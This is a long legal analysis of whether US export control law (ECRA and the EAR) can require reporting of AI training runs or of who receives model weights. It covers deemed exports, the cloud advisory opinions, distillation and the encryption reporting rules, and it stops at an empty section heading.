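# The Export Control Reform Act, AI Model Weights and the Services of US Persons

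## What the Export Control Reform Act covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main United States statute on exports of civilian items that also have military uses. It lets the Commerce Department require a licence before goods, software or technical information leave the country or are passed to foreigners. The department can also restrict a short list of activities by Americans, such as helping with foreign weapons programmes. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). From January 2025 to November 2026, those rules also listed the weights of some AI models.

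Suppose a US company with an all-American staff trains a large AI model in a Texas data centre and keeps the finished model on its own servers. Can Commerce use export law to make the company report the training run, or report who receives the model's weights if it later shares them? Either rule would create a reporting duty, which requires the company to inform the government but not to get its permission. ECRA is mostly about permission, so the answer depends on how much reporting a licensing statute can support and whether anything the company did counts as an export.

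### Model weights and training compute

An AI model is a program that runs data through a long series of mathematical operations. Its developers first write code that sets out how those operations are arranged, which is called the architecture. Before training, the model's outputs are close to meaningless. During training, the developers feed in large amounts of data while an optimisation algorithm scores the outputs and adjusts the weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how heavily the result of each operation counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that first put weights on the control list, describes them as valuable intellectual property. Architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power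 can run the model without repeating the training.

Regulators measure the size of a training run in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The 2025 control covered closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 operations or more, as a client alert on JD Supra explained. Engineers can estimate the total from the model or from the hardware. Training the usual kind of language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, two to produce a prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 10^26 operations. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would reach that total in about 116 days. A reporting rule based on such a threshold would also have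 to settle whether abandoned runs and later fine-tuning count towards it.

Governments want the two reports for different reasons. A report on a training run would give early warning, because a run of this size occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months before anyone can test what the model can do. Officials can measure compute in advance, though it is a rough guide to capability and gets rougher as developers learn to do more with fewer operations. A report on recipients deals with an irreversible loss. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. The bureau also feared that advanced models would help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons and would support offensive cyber operations.

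### From emergency powers to a permanent statute

ECRA replaced the Export Administration Act of 1979, which had an expiry date. The 1979 act lapsed more than once, for the last time in August 2001. President George W. Bush then declared a national emergency and, in Executive Order 13222, used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) to keep the export rules in force. IEEPA lets a president regulate foreign commerce during a declared emergency, and the president has to renew the declaration every year. Routine licensing of dual-use exports (items with both civilian and military uses) depended on these emergency powers for 17 years.

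Congress ended the arrangement on 13 August 2018, when ECRA became law as part of the annual defence authorisation act. ECRA repealed most of the 1979 act, as listed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter. Congress kept the existing regulations, defining the EAR to include both those that presidents had maintained under IEEPA and those that Commerce would issue under the new act. Exporters had little to adjust to at first. A September 2018 briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, described ECRA as permanent authority for the EAR that wrote long-standing BIS policies into statute and required no changes to the regulations.

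The amending text of the January 2025 rule on weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, still cites the 2001 emergency order and IEEPA alongside ECRA as authority for the regulations. Congress also copied a limit from IEEPA into ECRA. Under section 4813(b), Commerce generally may not use ECRA to control the export of anything that IEEPA protects from regulation, including personal communications and many informational materials such as books and films.

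ECRA does not cover every sensitive export. In *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a Congressional Research Service study, Fergusson and Kerr (2021) list it beside IEEPA and the Arms Export Control Act, the statute for defence articles. ECRA occupies sections 4801 to 4852 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Lawyers sometimes cite it by the section numbers of the original public law, so "section 1758" and "section 4817" are the same provision.

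### The two grants of power

The central provision is section 4812, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*. Under subsection (a) the President "shall control" two things:

- "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items" subject to US jurisdiction, whether an American or a foreigner is moving them;
- the activities of US persons, anywhere in the world, that relate to specific weapons, foreign maritime nuclear projects, or foreign military, security or intelligence services.

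The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, summarised these powers when it ruled on the 2025 AI rule. That decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), describes the second grant as power over "certain high-risk activities of U.S. persons". The President exercises both grants mainly through Commerce.

The list of activities has no catch-all entry. Congress amended the text in December 2022 to cover foreign security services as well as military and intelligence ones. The list does not include training an AI model or renting out computing power. A rule about the Texas run therefore needs either an item that moves in one of the ways the first grant describes or a link between the run and a listed activity.

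Both grants serve a statement of policy in section 4811. The text in the U.S. Code (2021) allows export controls only to the extent necessary for national security or foreign policy, and only "after full consideration of the impact on the economy". Controls should focus on core technologies that could pose a serious threat, and they should not erode American leadership in science and manufacturing. Paragraph (9) calls for "robust capabilities in monitoring, intelligence, and investigation", which is the passage most helpful to someone who wants a reporting duty. Paragraph (11) is the least helpful, because it permits the use of the act's powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Read literally, this is a demanding test, since restricting a technology and keeping the lead in it often conflict. It also means that general curiosity about domestic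 AI development probably would not justify a rule. The government would need to connect the information to exports or to the listed activities.

### What counts as an export

Section 4801 of the U.S. Code defines an "item" as "a commodity, software, or technology". "Technology" includes information, whether or not it has a physical form, that is "necessary for the development, production, or use" of an item. BIS classified model weights as technology when it listed them in 2025.

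"Export" has two meanings in the Act. The first is the "shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States" in any manner, which includes uploading a file to a foreign server. The second is the "release or transfer of technology or source code" to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export and which has its own detailed rules. A "reexport" is a shipment or transmission "from a foreign country to another foreign country", or a release of technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States. An "in-country transfer" is "a change in the end-use or end user" of an item "within the same foreign country".

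Applied to the Texas company, and assuming that its weights are technology on the control list, the definitions sort the possible hand-offs as follows.

| What happens to the weights | Statutory category |
| --- | --- |
| The company sends them to its own office in Toronto | Export |
| The Toronto office forwards them to a customer in London | Reexport |
| The London customer passes them to another London firm | In-country transfer |
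| An engineer in Austin, in the country on a temporary work visa, receives them | Export (deemed) |
| The company gives them to a US firm in Dallas whose staff are all American | None |
| The company trains the model and keeps the weights on its own servers in Texas | None |

The fifth row matters most for a duty to report recipients. By definition, an "in-country transfer" must take place within a foreign country, so the term does not cover a transfer from Austin to Dallas, even though it sounds as if it should.

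A wider reading of "export" has one textual argument in its favour. Congress wrote that "export" *includes* the two branches, whereas "in-country transfer" *means* what its definition states, and lawyers usually read "includes" as leaving a list open. That might let BIS add a closely related case. Covering a transaction that crosses no border and involves no foreign person would be much harder to justify, because both listed branches have one or the other, as does the ordinary meaning of "export".

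The 1979 act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2014), defined "export" slightly more broadly. It also included a transfer to any person, inside or outside the United States, "with the knowledge or intent" that the goods or technology would go to an unauthorised recipient. Congress left this out of the 2018 definition, but section 4819 now covers much of the same conduct. It forbids anyone to sell or transfer an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Under this rule, the Austin company's transfer of the weights to the Dallas firm is unlawful if the company knows that the firm plans to smuggle them to an embargoed country, but not if it knows of no past or planned violation.

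Two other sets of terms cause confusion. The regulations treat almost everything located in the United States, including the model in Texas, as "subject to the EAR". In practice this means that the rules will apply if someone exports the item, not that they already restrict it. The definitions of "United States person" and "foreign person" also overlap. For export controls, a US person includes "any person in the United States", while a foreign person is any individual who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The engineer on the work visa is therefore both. The activity rules bind that engineer like any American, and giving the engineer controlled technology is still an export.

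The Act's controls apply regardless of payment or corporate structure. Section 4812(c) imposes them "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", including voluntary decisions, arrangements within a company and joint ventures. A laboratory that shares weights for free with its own foreign subsidiary has still exported them.

### How a control works

BIS starts by listing an item. Section 4813 of the U.S. Code requires Commerce to keep a list of controlled items, now called the Commerce Control List, and a second list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. Each entry on the item list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 4E091, the number BIS gave to closed model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Entries can be very specific. The first paragraph of 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, covers a chip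 whose "total processing performance", a measure of how much arithmetic it can do per second, is 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip that scores at least 1,600 if its performance per unit of area is high enough.

The exporter then classifies its product by comparing it with the entries, and can ask BIS for a ruling when the answer is unclear. Most commercial products match no entry and go into a residual class called EAR99, which rarely needs a licence unless the buyer, the use or the destination is a problem. If the product does match an entry, the exporter checks whether that ECCN needs a licence for the destination country. The 2025 rule required a licence to export listed weights to any destination. Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026, so the list no longer has an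 entry for model weights.

An exporter that needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which charges no fee. Other departments, usually Defense, State and Energy, take part in the decision. In section 4815 Congress set a non-binding aim of deciding applications within about 30 days. It also required Commerce to refuse any export that would do significant harm to the US defence industrial base, and applicants must supply the information for that assessment. BIS publishes a review policy for each kind of item and destination, so applicants can see how it is likely to decide. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

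Commerce may attach conditions to a licence. It may also create exceptions, which let a class of exports go ahead without an application if the exporter meets stated terms. Those terms can include filing a report. The November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts shipments to US-headquartered companies there if the government receives certain reports. An exporter accepts this duty in return for not needing a licence. The company in Texas already needs no licence for anything it has done, so Commerce can't offer it an exception in return for reports. Section 4813 also contains a general power to require information "necessary to carry out" the act, and any reporting rule for domestic training runs would have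 to rely on that power.

Commerce can sometimes impose a licence requirement without amending the regulations. Section 4813(a)(15) lets it notify people "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence to export. Practitioners call this notice an is-informed letter. It is private and quick, and it can cover an item that has no entry of its own on the control list. But the notice concerns a licence "required to export", so this power too applies only where there is an export. A parallel power in section 4813(e) covers US persons' support for weapons programmes.

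Under section 4819 (*Penalties*) of the U.S. Code, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also impose civil fines without proving wilfulness, after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The statute set the maximum civil fine at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and inflation adjustments had raised the first figure to $374,474 by January 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page. For a company that depends on foreign sales, the worst sanction may be a denial order, which bars it from every transaction subject to the EAR and makes it unlawful for others to take part in such transactions with it. A temporary order can last 180 days, and BIS can issue one without first hearing the company.

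Section 4819 makes it unlawful to fail to comply with "any reporting or recordkeeping requirements" of the EAR. Congress evidently expected the regulations to contain reporting duties, and it backed them with the same penalties as the licence rules. But those penalties apply to the breach of a valid duty, and the clause does little to settle whether BIS had the power to create a given duty.

### Emerging and foundational technologies

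Control lists tend to cover technology that already exists and already causes concern. Congress tried to correct for this in section 4817 of the U.S. Code, which sets up a standing process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to US national security and that existing controls miss. The provision grew out of a reform of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It addresses a worry that a foreign partner could use a joint venture to obtain technology it could not get by buying the firm.

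The President leads the process together with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies. They draw on public information, intelligence, what CFIUS has learned from its reviews, and advice from outside experts. Before choosing a technology, they must consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would slow its spread. The process must also include a period of public notice and comment, although section 4821 exempts most rulemaking under ECRA from the normal federal requirement to consult the public first.

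Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls" on its export, reexport or in-country transfer. Commerce can choose the level of control, but it must at least require a licence for any country under a US embargo. That includes countries under an arms embargo, such as China. Section 4817 also lets Commerce impose interim controls before it finishes a regulation, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", as it does in an is-informed letter. The State Department must propose the technology to the international export control groups. If a group has not agreed to control it after three years, the agency responsible may decide whether national security justifies keeping the unilateral US control.

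Congress wrote several exceptions. Commerce does not have to require a licence when, for instance, a US company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers, together with the accompanying information, or contributes to an industry standard. When a joint venture applies for a licence under this section, Commerce may require it to name any foreign person with a significant ownership interest in a foreign participant. This disclosure rule applies only to licence applicants, so it offers little support for requiring a report outside the licensing process.

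Section 4817 widens the range of technologies that BIS can control but does not change the meaning of "export". If the agencies identified the training methods behind the most capable models, Commerce would have to require a licence to send those methods to China. A company using them in Texas with American staff would still not need a licence.

Commerce was slow to use the process. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, complained that the department had asked for comments on emerging technologies and then, in August 2020, on foundational ones, but had not drawn up the lists the act called for. *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*, an article by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reported the criticism. BIS can also add items under its general listing power without consulting the public first.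 Its control on closed model weights took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register, and public comments were due by 15 May.

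## Deemed exports: foreign staff, cloud users and model weights

Most of an AI company's dealings with foreigners don't involve shipping anything. For example, an engineer on a work visa opens a file in San Francisco, or a customer in Toronto types a question into a web page. Whether either event is an export depends on part 734 of the EAR, much of which BIS rewrote in 2016, and on three BIS letters about cloud computing written between 2009 and 2014.

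### Release

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines exports to include any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". They also include deemed exports, in which a foreign person inside the country receives source code or technology because someone is "releasing or otherwise transferring" it. This part of the definition leaves out object code. A deemed export is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a release to a Chinese-born engineer who became a French citizen and now works in California on a visa is an export to France. Once the engineer has a green card, later releases are not exports, because a permanent resident is not a foreign person.

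Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects something in a way that "reveals" it, or when someone passes it to a foreign person orally or in writing. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the BIS rule that introduced this wording, explains that a brief look at a machine is not necessarily a release, because it may teach the viewer nothing. The rule also says that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. Some commenters wanted the text to say that an inspection must "actually" reveal technology, and BIS answered that the intent was already clear.

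One commenter found the words "otherwise transferring" confusing, but the Bureau of Industry and Security kept them because releases are only a subset of transfers. This broader wording probably helps the government with model weights. Someone who scrolls through a file of a trillion numbers learns very little, so inspection arguably reveals nothing. But copying the file onto that person's laptop looks like a transfer whether or not the person learns anything.

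Passwords and decryption keys, which the regulations call "access information", have their own rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first proposed to treat handing over a key as an export in itself, but revised the rule after commenters objected that this would make keys controlled items, separate from the data they unlock. Under the final text, a person who uses a key to access the technology causes its release and needs the same authorisation as an exporter would, even if they don't know that a licence rule applies. A person who hands over the key needs authorisation only if they know that an unauthorised release will follow. BIS gave the example of a hacked database, where the hacker is responsible for the release, not the unwitting company that stored the data.

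### Source code and object code

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into object code, which a computer can execute but people can hardly read. For deemed exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security kept an older policy of treating source code as if it were technology. The policy makes sense if the purpose is to control know-how, since an engineer can learn much more about how a program works from its source code than from its object code.

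The exclusion of object code applies only inside the United States. A company that gives a compiled program to a foreign engineer in Texas has not exported it, but sending the same program to Germany is an export because the first branch of the definition of export covers every kind of item. Encryption software has its own definition. ECRA's definition of a deemed export also mentions only technology and source code, so BIS would have difficulty adding object code by regulation.

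### What model weights are

Weights do not fit neatly into any of these categories. The Bureau of Industry and Security called AI models "software programs" and weights "numerical parameters" in its 2025 diffusion rule, but listed the weights as technology.

The case for treating weights as technology starts from the EAR's definition, which is longer than the statute's and also covers information necessary for the operation of an item. Weights fit this definition because nobody can run a trained model without them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are "the actual technology item itself". *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay about a model made by the US company Anthropic, also concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

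The 2025 control also suggests that BIS did not think of weights as object code. Two law firm summaries, ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, report that the control exempted certain deemed exports. BIS would have had no reason to write that exemption if it had thought weights were object code, because giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export.

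One could reasonably object to classifying weights as "technology", which has to be information *for* some item, as a blueprint is information for making an engine. Weights look more like part of the engine. The EAR's list of forms that technology can take does include "models", but the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces that word back to at least 1996, well before today's AI models.

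The term "source code" fits model weights poorly, because nobody wrote the weights and nobody can read them as instructions. (The code for a model's architecture and training is ordinary source code.) Weights are closer to object code, since people can't read either one and an automatic process produces both. But the EAR define object code as an executable form converted from source code, and weights are not compiled from source code. They are numbers that a program reads while it runs. They might still count as software when a company packages them with the code that runs them.

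The label makes the most difference for foreign staff in the United States:

| If weights are | Copy given to a foreign engineer in the US | Unencrypted copy sent abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | Export | Export |
| Source code | Export | Export |
| Object code or other software | Not an export | Export |
| Neither technology nor software | Not an export | Probably not an export |

The possibility in the last row is the least likely. It follows from a note in the 2016 rule, under which information outside the definition of "technology" is not subject to the EAR.

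Two exclusions could take weights out of the EAR even if the weights count as technology. One covers published weights, as it generally covers published code. The other covers the results of fundamental research, but only if the researchers intend to publish them. The Bureau of Industry and Security added a note that results become subject to the EAR once a researcher or company decides to keep them proprietary, so a company with closed weights cannot rely on this exclusion.

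BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. It formally removed the entry for closed weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. These steps ended the entry's licence requirement but did not change the definition of an export. Weights that count as technology but match no entry are now EAR99. A company that gives its weights to a French engineer in San Francisco may therefore be making an export that needs no licence, and a reporting duty could in principle cover such exports.

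### The cloud computing opinions

BIS first dealt with remote computing in a letter of January 2009. A company had asked about "grid" and "cloud" services, in which customers store data or run programs on someone else's computers over the internet. The company said that the provider could not see which application a customer was running. It put five questions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered them in turn:

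- Providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The answer changes if the provider also sends non-public software or manuals that are subject to the rules.
- The separate restrictions on US persons still apply. A provider needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability.
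- The provider is not the exporter of data that a foreign user generates and takes abroad, since the user gets the main benefit.
- Some computers had gone abroad under a licence exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them. That bar does not apply to a cloud that spreads work over many machines when nobody can tell which one a user has reached.
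- The provider does not have to ask about customers' nationality.

The last answer makes it harder to compile a list of foreign users, because providers don't have to collect one of the facts the list would need. BIS did say that a provider should consider a user's *location* if it knows that the user will take part in certain missile activities.

The second letter concerned the provider's own staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists it on its *Advisory Opinions* page as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", dated 11 January 2011. BIS said that a provider does not make a deemed export when a foreign network administrator monitors or screens controlled technology that customers have put on its servers. It reasoned that the provider is not an exporter and so cannot make a deemed export. The trade lawyer Clif Burns disputed this reasoning in the Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto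 the Breach* (2011), arguing that people who give a foreigner access to controlled technology are deemed exporters even though they export nothing in the ordinary sense.

Burns seems to have the better of that argument. The current definition of a deemed export covers the release of technology to a foreign person, and it doesn't require whoever released it to be an exporter of another kind. The letter also left the customer at legal risk. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) warned clients that the first two opinions placed the burden of compliance on the user of a cloud service instead of the provider. An AI company that rents servers for its weights is such a user, so it may have made a deemed export if foreign administrators at the hosting firm can read the files.

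The third letter deals with the service most like an online AI model. In September 2014 a company asked whether foreign government users would need a licence for certain restricted encryption software offered through "cloud-based storefronts", where customers use an application on a remote server without downloading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that these users would not need one. The foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back, and the software stays where it is. If the company moves the software to a foreign server, that is an export, but later use by foreign governments is not a reexport.

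Burns called this a literalist view in the Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*. A foreigner who uses Photoshop on a US server gets nearly everything a download would provide, but the legal result depends on whether the code crossed a border. Burns also warned that the Treasury Department's sanctions cover services, so a US provider can break the law by serving a customer in Iran even if it exports no software there.

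The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the same approach to services in the 2016 rule. It told two commenters who had asked about services that the EAR do not control them "as such", apart from the weapons-related restrictions on US persons and a ban on servicing items involved in a violation. The rules cover movements of commodities, software and technology, whether or not these happen in the course of a service, so a consultant who emails controlled designs to a foreign client has exported them.

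These letters are weaker authority than the regulations. The 2009 letter says that different facts may lead to different obligations, and the cloud provider it described rented out machines for customers' own jobs, whereas an AI company supplies the model that generates the answer. The 2014 letter is closer to the AI case because its provider also supplied the application, but it cautions that "there may be export of technology in this context".

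Still, the letters mattered in practice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that the EAR did not directly discuss cloud computing and that BIS was the only main export agency to have issued formal guidance on the subject. Mayer Brown found all three letters still on the BIS website in June 2026. That month, Commerce departed from them by ordering Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models.

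### Encrypted storage abroad

Before 2016, saving a controlled file to a cloud server in another country was an export, just like emailing it there, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explained to clients. The 2016 rule created an exclusion, now in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*. Sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if all of these conditions hold:

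- The material is unclassified.
- The owner protects it with end-to-end encryption.
- The encryption meets the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or a successor, or works at least as well.
- The owner does not intentionally store it in a country in Country Group D:5, the group under a US arms embargo, which includes China and Russia.

End-to-end encryption here means that the data stays encrypted from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt it. Each boundary must lie within a single country. The sender and recipient can be the same, so a company can store its own files abroad. Internet traffic that only passes through China does not count as stored there. The proposed rule would have required the data to stay encrypted until the intended recipient opened it. Companies pointed out that their own systems decrypt and re-encrypt traffic, for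 instance to scan for viruses, and the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to allow this inside either party's boundary.

The exclusion suits a backup copy of model weights much better than a model in use, because it covers only sending, taking and storing, while ordinary chips compute on decrypted weights. A company might argue that its own server room abroad is the recipient's security boundary and that nobody else holds the keys. The wording gives that argument some support, but I would not expect a careful exporter to rely on it without asking BIS.

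### Four people and one set of weights

Suppose a US company keeps its weights private, and a foreign engineer in its San Francisco office has a password that allows copying them. Being able to copy the weights does not count as a release. If the engineer downloads them, that is probably a deemed export to the engineer's country, but this depends on the weights being technology, as BIS classified them in 2025. If they are object code, the download is not an export.

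A second foreign engineer in the same office can only send the model questions and never sees its weights. Under the 2016 rule, the company therefore has not released the model to this engineer, however the weights are categorized. Until June 2026, that conclusion was about as safe as any in this area.

Rozenshtein argues that the model's output could itself be technology if it is information necessary to develop or use some other item under the EAR, such as software for cyberattacks. The company clearly releases each answer to whoever asked for it. But most answers would not need a licence, because published information is outside the EAR, and an entry that controls technology "required" for a product covers only the part that is "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it runs at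 400 MHz or more. If methods A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it past 400, only D and E are "required". Under such an entry, the model would release controlled technology if it explained an unpublished method D to the engineer, but not if it explained method A.

The third person is a customer in Canada who uses the model online. Under the 2014 opinion there is no export of software, and I think the same reasoning covers the weights, which stay on the US server. I am fairly confident in this as a reading of the old doctrine, but less confident that it will hold, given the June 2026 order. Unlike the second engineer's answers, the customer's leave the United States, so an answer that contains technology subject to the EAR is an export by transmission. It is unclear who the exporter would be. The 2009 opinion made the user responsible for derived data, but that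 user was running its own job.

The last case is the operator of a data centre abroad that stores the weights. If the company sends them unencrypted, it has exported them. This is the most certain of the four answers because it holds whether weights are technology or software. It is almost as certain that storage outside the arms-embargoed countries is not an export if the company meets the encryption conditions and keeps the keys. If the data centre also runs the model on decrypted weights, an export has probably occurred.

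The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made much the same distinction in January 2025. It said its strategy concerned the physical location of weights and large chip clusters. It imposed no new restrictions on access through applications or programming interfaces, which is how the second engineer and the Canadian customer use the model.

### Distillation

The best argument for treating online access as an export is that a user can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a trained model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. The new model has different weights and perhaps a different architecture, but it learns to imitate the old one. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek extract capabilities in this way. Commerce could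 argue that access amounts to release if querying can produce a substitute for the model.

The essay replies with a comparison to object code, which the EAR exclude from deemed exports even though engineers can reverse-engineer a compiled program and recover something like its source code. That work is hard and inefficient. If handing over a compiled program does not count as a release despite the possibility of laborious extraction, answering questions should not count as one either. A foreign engineer with object code has more than the user of an online model, since the engineer holds the whole program and can take it apart in private.

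I find this persuasive for foreigners inside the United States but less so for customers abroad. Sending object code to another country is an export, so the comparison does not settle their case. The 2014 opinion is better authority for them. A foreign user of a remote application can also study what it does and build a rival, yet BIS did not treat that as an export of the application.

The analogy also has a weak point. Reverse engineering object code recovers a design, while distillation directly yields a working model, which may be closer to what export controls are meant to prevent. But that is an argument about harm, and the test under the definition is whether someone has revealed or transferred technology. The technology that BIS listed in 2025 was the weights, and even successful distillation does not transfer the original weights.

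At most, the argument might support a narrower rule about customers who query a model on an industrial scale. Section 734.15(b) covers "any act" that causes a release, by means of a password "or otherwise", and Commerce could argue that a distillation campaign is such an act. It would first have to show that the campaign releases technology. Even then, the hacked-database example suggests that the distiller would have caused the release, unless the AI company knew about the campaign.

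### What a list of foreign recipients could rest on

The legal basis for requiring a company to list foreign recipients would be strongest where it sends usable weights abroad. That is an export under either plausible classification, and later moves to other foreign countries or users are reexports or in-country transfers. The list would mostly name organisations, because a Bureau of Industry and Security licence to release technology to a company normally also covers the permanent foreign employees of the authorised facility.

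If weights are technology, the list could include foreign engineers in the United States. The definition would support naming those who have received or opened the weights, but not everyone with a password, because potential access is not a release. BIS could still say that it needs the names of everyone with a password to check for actual releases, but it would then be relying on its general power to require information.

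Storing encrypted copies of model weights with a host does not currently count as an export, because BIS chose in 2016 to exclude encrypted files. ECRA's definition of an export has no such exception, so BIS could probably narrow the exclusion for model weights by amending its own regulation.

Online customers are harder to include. Until June 2026, BIS's published position was that remote use is a service and that providers need not ask about nationality. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to remote access. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing rules had not traditionally covered such access. Without such a law, justifying a list of foreign account holders would require either the disputed view that access is an export or evidence that particular customers had received controlled technology in the model's answers.

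The statute does not cover transfers to American recipients in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms this in section 734.18, which excludes domestic transfers of technology or software to anyone "who is not a foreign person".

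## Encryption software: export reports, published code and free speech

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department licensed its export under the rules for munitions. In December of that year President Clinton transferred control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which added them to the EAR. The encryption rules are the closest precedent for a duty to report who receives an AI model, because they have long required some software exporters to name their foreign customers.

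Licensing continued after encryption moved to Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, the EAR section on the subject, requires a licence to send controlled encryption products to any country except Canada. It explains that the government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not for any ideas it might convey. The underlying worry, which a State Department official had described in a court declaration, was that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to hide their communications from the United States.

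Few exporters need to apply for a licence, since most encryption products qualify for a licence exception called ENC. Many exporters must file reports to use the exception.

### What encryption exporters report

| Duty | Who files | What the government receives | What the filing makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semiannual sales report | Exporters of sensitive encryption products | Products, quantities, and names and addresses of distributors or direct recipients | Export under ENC, once the exporter has asked BIS to classify the product |
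| Annual self-classification report | Exporters of less sensitive products that BIS has not classified | A list of products, with no customers | Export under ENC without waiting for a government review |
| Notice of published source code | Anyone who publishes code containing non-standard cryptography | The code's internet address, or a copy | The code leaves the EAR altogether |

All three filings go both to BIS and to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA).

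The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out the first two duties. Its sensitive category includes high-capacity network equipment, tools for breaking into networks and, most relevant to AI, unpublished encryption source code. A company must send BIS technical information about such a product before exporting it. Exports to a list of favoured countries can usually start at once, but many other exports must wait 30 days.

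Suppose a US firm sells 40 high-speed network gateways to a private telephone company in Brazil in March. By 1 August it must report the buyer's name and address, the product and the quantity. If the buyer were in Canada, Australia or the United Kingdom, the firm would not have to report the sale. If it sold through a Brazilian distributor, it would have to name the distributor, but it would have to name the final customers only if it had collected their details anyway.

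Some reports also cover what the recipient does with the software. A US company that supplies source code to a manufacturer based outside the favoured countries, for use in a commercial product, must name the manufacturer. Once the product is on sale, the company must also give BIS a technical description of it, if the company has one. But a company can share encryption items with its foreign employees for internal use without reporting anything.

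Before 2010, exporters of many ordinary encryption products had to wait 30 days for a technical review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) let them register and export immediately, provided that they later listed the exported products in a new annual report. An exporter lists each product only once, in a spreadsheet due on 1 February. An exporter with nothing new to add sends an email saying so.

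The notice requirement for published source code was also a concession. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration (2000), as BIS was then called, allowed people to export open-source encryption code without a review if they sent the government the code's internet address, or a copy, by the time of export. This requirement was at first part of a licence exception called TSU. BIS later moved it to the general section on encryption and made it a condition for taking the code outside the EAR.

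BIS cut back these duties in March 2021. Publishers now have to give notice only if their code contains non-standard cryptography, which roughly means proprietary or unpublished methods. BIS expected the change to reduce notices about publicly available encryption software by 80%, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021). Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021), a law firm alert, explains that the same rule ended annual reports for most mass-market products, such as smartphones and phone apps. It also dropped a similar email notice for most beta-test software exported under a third licence exception, TMP. Goodwin adds that many individual programmers and small companies had overlooked the source code notice anyway.

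### Published software and open-weight models

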